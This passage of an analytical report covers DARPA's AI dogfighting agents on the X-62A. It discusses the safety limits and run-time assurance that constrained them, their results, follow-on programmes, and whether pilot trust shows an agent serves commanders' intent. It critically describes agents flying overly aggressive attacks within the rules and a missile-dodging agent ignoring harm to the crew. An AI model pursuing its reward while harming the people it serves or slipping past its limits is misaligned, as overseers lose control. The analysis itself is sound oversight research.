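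A limit on closing speed does little to hinder an attacker coming from behind. Under the contest's damage formula, an attacker that starts 3,000 feet away, closes as fast as the limit allows and aims perfectly would destroy its opponent in about four seconds, while still about 1,900 feet away. An agent that can reach a good position first therefore need not lose kills, but the limit would remove the quick exchange from the front that won most of Heron's fights.

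### What kept the agents within the training rules?

DARPA said that the AI broke none of the training rules during the test campaign, according to FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The published accounts credit this mostly to limits in the software and to changes that engineers made between flights. They don't describe the safety pilots as playing an active part.

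Kohler reports that the test pilots never used their safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either. But the safety pilots made the tests possible. Because they could disconnect the AI, nobody had to prove in advance that a learned policy was safe in every situation, which would have been impossible.

The agents controlled the X-62A through the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), software built by Johns Hopkins APL. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead, said in a 2024 press release that the agents can't fly the aircraft without it. As part of this work, APL also implemented the training rules, safety protocols and simulated weapons, and its team monitored the rules in the software before Kendall's flight. AFRL credits the X-62A's own safety trip system with letting the team fly changed agents within hours without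 airworthiness problems. AFRL does not explain what tripped the system, but such systems generally disconnect a controller when it crosses a set limit.

These limits were a form of run-time assurance, though a blunter one than the system described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which flew on the X-62A in September 2024, a year after the first dogfights. The system's developers believed it was the first of its kind on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. It blends the pilot's command with a pre-planned escape manoeuvre, using a weight λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot has full control, at 1 the escape manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command, and λ rises gradually as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and 14 tests, the system kept the aircraft within limits on G, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Its developers intend it to supervise AI agents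 too, but in these flights it supervised only a human.

Engineers also built some limits into training. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early simulations lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it, and the team added them before the live dogfights. Shield AI's limit on closing speed is the clearest case of a correction that pilots requested and engineers made through training. Shield AI does not say whether the limit was a penalty in the reward, a hard constraint or something else.

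Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Aerospace America in 2024 that engineers often rewrote software overnight and uploaded it while the X-62A was taxiing or already airborne. Citing a DARPA video, Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team worked hard to encode safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Kohler's 100,000 lines may include the agents, the safety limits and the software connecting them to the aircraft, but nobody has published a breakdown.

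The design of the tests also helped. The agents had to be routinely safe in simulation before they flew, and they started with defensive set-ups, where they had less reason to rush at the other aircraft. Their human opponents knew the training rules and could also keep their distance.

DARPA's claim of no violations doesn't show how well the agents themselves had learned the rules. An agent could have a clean record because it always turned away in time, or because the software or a knock-it-off call stopped it whenever it pressed too close to the limit. Shield AI's stopping distance of 1,000 feet was twice the Air Force's minimum for practice, so a fight could end early without anyone breaking a training rule. Counts of how often a software limit took effect or somebody called off a fight would help to separate these cases, but neither DARPA nor the Air Force has published them.

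On balance, the evidence still favours a combination of training and software limits. The agents probably respected most of the limits without being stopped, because frequent interventions would have spoilt many fights and made the agents hard to assess, and Shield AI made near-zero safety violations a priority when it prepared its agents. But the software limits would have mattered in any situation that training had missed. An uncrewed wingman would have no safety pilot as a backup, so it would be important to know how often the software limits were needed.

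The pilots complained about aggressive gun attacks by Shield AI's agent. If DARPA is right that the agents broke no training rules, this agent obeyed every rule and still did not fly as the pilots wanted.

### Who won?

Hefron declined to give the outcome of the first dogfights, citing classification, and the teams have not published their reward functions. Copp reported in May 2024 that some of the versions being tested were already beating human pilots, but gave no numbers.

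Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill to career pilots* quotes Kendall as saying that on his own flight the AI had "roughly an even fight" with a very good pilot who had two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot, and that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 when he lost 5–0, so the two opponents had similar experience. But the comparison is weak evidence that the agents lost much of their advantage outside the simulator, because the agents, weapons and limits were different, and Kendall was a passenger who had publicly supported the programme. The sample was also small. If 12 set-ups had been independent fights, an agent with a 70 per cent chance of winning each would have won six or fewer about one time in eight. Some set-ups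 may have started with one side at a disadvantage, as in the 2023 tests.

The missing structural limits may also help explain the narrower gap. Hefron said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in computer simulations. Those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft. At 750 feet per second, an aircraft at 11 G turns about 5 degrees a second faster than one at 9 G. If the simulator allowed 11 G, an agent that used it could get from an even position to the tail of an opponent limited to 9 G in about 36 seconds. Nobody has said how far the simulated agents exceeded the limit, but a win that depended on exceeding it would not carry over to a real aircraft.

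Shield AI published the standards its agents had to meet before they flew, but not their results in the air. The company expected an agent to destroy its opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights it began with the advantage, and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. Shield AI also measured how smoothly the agent flew, how efficiently it used G and how accurately it aimed.

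These targets are closer to what a commander wants than the Trials' score was. A defending agent could meet its target just by surviving, whereas the Trials' knockout rounds counted only kills. Shield AI lists no target for fights that begin on even terms, in which the head-on attack had been so effective. The targets tested agents after training, so the reward used in training may have been quite different.

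### The X-62A since 2024

The X-62A kept flying after the ACE dogfights. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to dodge missiles. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, the same method used for the small interceptor. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that real conditions would fall within the range the agents had practised.

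The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five were used in about half a dozen live flights in autumn 2025. The missiles were simulated. The crew took over when an agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety parameter. Pilots recognised most of the manoeuvres. To go left, however, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away from the turn, and the negative G lifted the crew out of their seats. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

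The participants judged Have Remy a success because the agents' skills transferred to the real aircraft, not by the share of missiles dodged. A negative-G turn may be a good way to avoid a missile, though it can make people on board ill. That is no problem in an uncrewed aircraft, but in a crewed one it is another case of an agent ignoring a harm that its reward may not have penalised. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed has published that reward.

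Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes a Mission Systems Upgrade that will add radar and other sensors to the X-62A, so that engineers can test how agents work with combat systems and with other AI-controlled aircraft. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School also ran two test programmes on the aircraft. In HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. In HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers installed an outside company's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop an agent from breaking limits that users had set, though Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't explain how these rules worked. The next phase of the upgrade is due to add a new radar, the RTX PhantomStrike.

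HAVE HEAT dealt with the largest unrealistic advantage the agents had kept since 2020 by making the agent rely on what its sensor reported. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, using a sensor pod that follows an aircraft by its heat. This is the company's own account, and it does not say how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. An intercept means flying into a position to attack, which is easier than winning a dogfight.

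### Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements

DARPA followed ACE's flying work with Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which develops agents for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR* programme page describes a plan to test the agents first in crewed F-16s and then in an uncrewed combat aircraft.

DARPA (2026) reported in July 2026 that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the operational fleet, which engineers had fitted with an autonomy kit. The kit comes from VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint programme with the Air Force that began under ACE. The kit works without changes to the jet's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with a switch. On the first flight, from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a test pilot took off, handed over to the agent and took control back to land.

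Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the DARPA manager of AIR, told Aerospace America that the agents on DARPA's X-62A flights had "perfect" information and fought simulations rather than using live sensors. An Air Force test pilot had made a similar criticism in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writing that the X-62A flights lacked real sensors, uncooperative opponents and contested environments, among other things. The VENOM agents must use the same sensors, communications and weapon models as the pilots of other F-16s, and make decisions with the same incomplete information. Valpiani said all earlier DARPA and Air Force research had used some kind of simulation. HAVE HEAT is at least a partial exception, since its agent had flown on real sensor data three months earlier.

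AIR's flights follow roughly the order in which the Air Force trains a new pilot. The agents start with basic fighter manoeuvres, then fight one against one at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Next, they fight two against two, where each agent has to communicate with its partner, stay out of its way, share out targets and weapons, and follow the training rules. The last stage is four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. DARPA and the Air Force also plan to add electronic warfare, where an enemy tries to jam or deceive the agents.

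In the two-against-two stage, agents flying real aircraft would have to avoid hitting a friendly plane, a problem that arose in APL's simulated contest in 2021. Accounts of the X-62A's dogfights describe only one aircraft against one, so those flights could not show whether an agent would hold its fire to avoid hitting a partner.

DARPA seems likely to disclose as little about how AIR's agents learn as it did about ACE's. It has spent more than $132 million on the programme, according to budget documents, and declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors developed the agents. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who took over from Valpiani, told the defence news publisher Shephard that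 he planned to move from flights with one aircraft to several.

The agents are eventually meant for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In every ACE and AIR test flight so far, a safety pilot could stop the agent, but those aircraft will have no pilot aboard. Unless someone on the ground or in a nearby aircraft can step in quickly enough, only training and software will keep the agents within the limits.

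## Does a pilot's trust show that the agent does what commanders want?

DARPA set out in ACE to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in combat autonomy. If pilots trust an agent only when it does what they want, their trust could show how well the agent does what commanders want. Measuring trust would also take much less work than checking each of the commanders' wishes separately.

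SoarTech, one of the eight Trials teams, won the contract to study trust, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa as partners. It planned to measure pilots' trust from their physiological data and how they used the system, compare that trust with what the autonomy could do, and then adjust the trust to match. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the team had measured trust by November 2021, and the comparison was "the next step".

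### How ACE measured trust

*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) distinguishes performance, whether a system can do what is required, from trust, whether people expect it to. ACE measured trust by dividing the pilot's attention. The pilot did a mission commander's job while the autonomy flew the dogfight, and an eye tracker on the helmet recorded where the pilot looked. A pilot who didn't trust the autonomy would be expected to keep checking the fight instead of getting on with the job.

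Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried to measure pilots' trust in flight. In nine live-flight scenes, nine evaluation pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that was flying their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task. They found three possible indicators of trust, which they checked against traditional questionnaires: how often pilots disconnected the autonomy, how much they looked across to check it, and how hard they were working. They left later research to determine whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

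In ACE's early trust flights, a human pilot stood in for the AI agent. Johns Hopkins APL, which advised on the trust work, described in 2021 how test pilots sat in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer fitted with sensors while the stand-in flew the manoeuvres from the front. Highland and colleagues probably used much the same arrangement. It was a sensible way to develop the measurements before any learned policy was ready to fly a jet. But the test pilots were trusting a colleague's flying, so their trust can't count as evidence for any agent trained by reinforcement learning.

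A later Test Pilot School project on trust, "Have Fortitude", supported ACE with L-29s at Edwards, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) examines how a pilot's workload changes with the phase of the fight, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions.

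*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), which ACE partly funded, again used simulated autonomy in live manoeuvres. Pilots did non-flying combat tasks with and without a system that guided how they divided their attention. Their trust and task performance were higher with the system, and their workload was lower.

Each indicator has at least one other explanation besides trust:

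| Indicator | Usual reading | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control | The pilot distrusts the agent | Whether a fault shows in time for the pilot to react |
| Looking across to check | More checking means less trust | The cockpit display, or a more demanding second task |
| Mental workload | A worried pilot works harder | The phase of the fight |
| Performance on the second task | Better when the pilot leaves the flying alone | Skill at that task |

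An experiment by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory suggests that the second task matters a great deal. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 Army aviators perform four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' stated trust nor the automation's reliability, which the researchers switched between 70 and 90 per cent, predicted how much they used it. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. A busy pilot in one of ACE's flights might likewise leave the agent alone because they had no time to do anything else.

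### What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), which describes SoarTech's approach, borrows a test from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. The test uses the agent's probability of succeeding at a task, the pilot's own probability of succeeding, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's probability.

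over-trust: estimate of agent > pilot > agent

under-trust: estimate of agent < pilot < agent

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of a certain kind of fight and the agent would win 40 per cent, but the pilot believes the agent would win 80 per cent. The pilot will hand over fights he or she should have flown. If the agent would actually win 70 per cent, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but the test does not count it as over-trust because handing over is the right choice.

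SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit to help pilots make this judgement. One cue showed whether the autonomy classed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was difficult to compute and useful only if it was reliable. Taylor notes that when the agent isn't good enough, calibration means telling the pilot to trust it less, which conflicts with DARPA's other aim of increasing trust.

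Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, measured how well people's trust in uncrewed wingmen was calibrated. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator with four simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, participants decided which of five contacts were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet showed a confidence level from the wingmen's combined sensors, and the experimenters controlled whether that advice was right. Participants learned the truth after each decision and rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission.

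Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or started badly, so it followed reliability only roughly. When the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong, trust was not significantly lower than when all five were right. When three bad recommendations came before two good ones, trust did not recover significantly. Participants seem to have formed a judgment early and kept it. (The paper's table gives a different order for two of the four missions. This paragraph uses the order in the paper's text, because only that order fits the results.)

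Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a simulator company that paid for the study, and they helped develop the trust scale they were testing. Ratings on the scale did not correlate significantly with how well people performed, although ratings on a longer questionnaire did. Participants also learned after every decision whether the machine had been right, an advantage that a flight lead often lacks.

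### Why a pilot's trust might be good evidence

Pilots have flown as wingmen, and many have led them, so they know what they want from a wingman even when they can't write it as a formula. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes aircrew as continuously assessing whether their colleagues and their aircraft will perform in a "predictable, consistent, and effective manner". Pilots used to making these assessments may notice a fault that no reward or score includes, as the test pilots did when they found Shield AI's agent too aggressive even though it followed the rules.

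Pilots also seem able to judge different machines separately. PsyPost reports an experiment in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots monitored several drones from a cockpit simulator. When one drone was unreliable, their trust in the others did not fall significantly.

Taylor's definition of trust also supports the argument. It is a standard one, in which trust is the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. A pilot who trusts an agent in this sense believes that it serves the pilot's goals. If that belief is well calibrated, the agent does serve them.

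How strongly a pilot's trust suggests that an agent does what commanders want depends on how likely pilots are to trust an agent that doesn't. Suppose pilots come to trust 90 per cent of agents that do what commanders want and 30 per cent of agents that don't. Learning that pilots trust a particular agent then triples the odds that it does what commanders want, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 75 per cent. But if pilots would trust 90 per cent of both kinds, their trust leaves the odds unchanged.

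The second case is the likely one when the pilots have only watched duels. An agent that would abandon a tanker to chase a decoy can fly identically to one that would stay when each faces a single opponent and has nothing to protect, so even pilots with excellent judgment might see no difference.

### Aim, judgement and first impressions

Banger's remarks after his defeat show how specific trust can be. He trusted the agent's aim enough to want it to take the head-on shot, but he didn't say he trusted it to decide when a shot was worth taking.

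Javorsek's 2022 briefing presents the Trials as a demonstration of automated aiming, alongside Death Claw, a system that took over the last part of aiming a gun at a ground target. Death Claw flew on the VISTA in 2017, and the pilots' comments were all positive. The pilots could judge nearly everything it did, because it only had to keep the gun on the target. Javorsek credits the Trials' winner with better "decision making" as well as better aim, but the only decisions in a duel are about how to win it.

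Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its duels, but its decisions about whether to fight match what its lead would want only half the time. The lead would win 60 per cent of the duels and decide correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the lead expects the agent to succeed 90 per cent of the time at both, the lead's trust is calibrated for winning but far too high for deciding whether to fight. By the test above, the lead should let the agent fly the fight but not decide whether to have one.

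SoarTech's display would not correct this mistake, because it measured trustworthiness by the agent's chance of winning. If the agent left the tanker to chase a decoy and had a 75 per cent chance of shooting the decoy down, the display would show the pilot a reassuring score of 75.

Winning may also earn an agent more trust than it deserves. The Trials, which Javorsek hoped would be a first step towards trust, consisted entirely of duels. If first impressions last as long as they did for Scielzo and Lin's participants, a spectacular start could keep trust high after the agent moves on to tasks it does badly. Smith and Schnell's result raises a similar concern, since pilots' trust rose when they got a better aid, although the agent had not improved.

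Counting disengagements has a different weakness, because it takes many flights to show that an agent is reliable. Javorsek proposed measuring hours per disengagement in air combat, as developers of self-driving cars report miles per disengagement. He cites an estimate that it takes 275 million miles to prove a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver, and the Air Force had one or two test aircraft. The absence of disengagements in the X-62A's dogfights is therefore limited evidence. An agent that needed taking over on one flight in ten would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a disengagement. The count also leaves out faults that don't lead the pilot to use the safety switch, which apparently included the overly aggressive approaches.

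Pilots have good reason to value predictability, but an agent that always flies straight at the nearest enemy is very predictable and, in the tanker scene, usually wrong. Javorsek rates traditional rule-based autopilots as very predictable with no novelty, and agents trained wholly by reinforcement learning as hard to explain but capable of new ideas. A pilot might well feel more comfortable with the autopilots. But commander's intent is meant for situations the rules did not foresee, so some of an agent's best choices could surprise the lead. Low trust is therefore also weak evidence that an agent doesn't do what commanders want.

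Pilots aren't always the right judges either. Taylor's definition refers to the individual's goals, and a lead who wants the wingman close by may disagree with a commander who is willing to lose it. Pilots also aren't necessarily slow to trust technology. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, they scored higher than the non-pilots on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust it (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), though they were also about 17 years older on average, which may explain some of the difference.

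### Testing the fit directly

A direct test would put the agent in scenarios where winning the fight conflicts with the mission, and ask experienced flight leads to write down what it should do before they see what it chose. The standard would be how often the leads agree with one another, because the agent can hardly be expected to match a lead more often than another lead does.

The most informative version of the test would keep the scene the same and change only the commander's intent. The tanker scene would work, since its four intents called for four different actions. An agent that always attacks would get one right, as would any other agent that isn't told the intent, because it can't tell the four cases apart. The test would show this without any dogfights, whereas a pilot who watched only the case that called for an attack would see the agent do the right thing.

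To keep the leads' admiration for the agent out of the results, the organisers could mix its flights with those of human wingmen and hide who flew which. They could also stop each recording before the outcome, so that the leads didn't excuse a bad decision because it ended in a lucky kill. Finally, they could ask the leads to predict the wingman's next move before asking whether they approved of it. Flights that the leads predicted correctly but disapproved of would be cases where predictability had hidden a mismatch with what they wanted.

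It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test for an air-combat agent. The closest candidate in ACE is the Trust Capstone, which the Test Pilot School hosted in late January 2023. DARPA said the event used simulators "to gauge pilot-agent alignment" and that trust-calibration flights in the X-62A would follow later that year. "Alignment" could mean that the agent's choices matched the pilots', which would make the Capstone a test of intent, or only that the pilots' trust matched the agent's reliability. DARPA does not seem to have published the scenes, the questions or the results. The published summaries of the Iowa flights describe a second task for the pilot, but no scene in which the agent had to choose between winning the fight and carrying out the mission.
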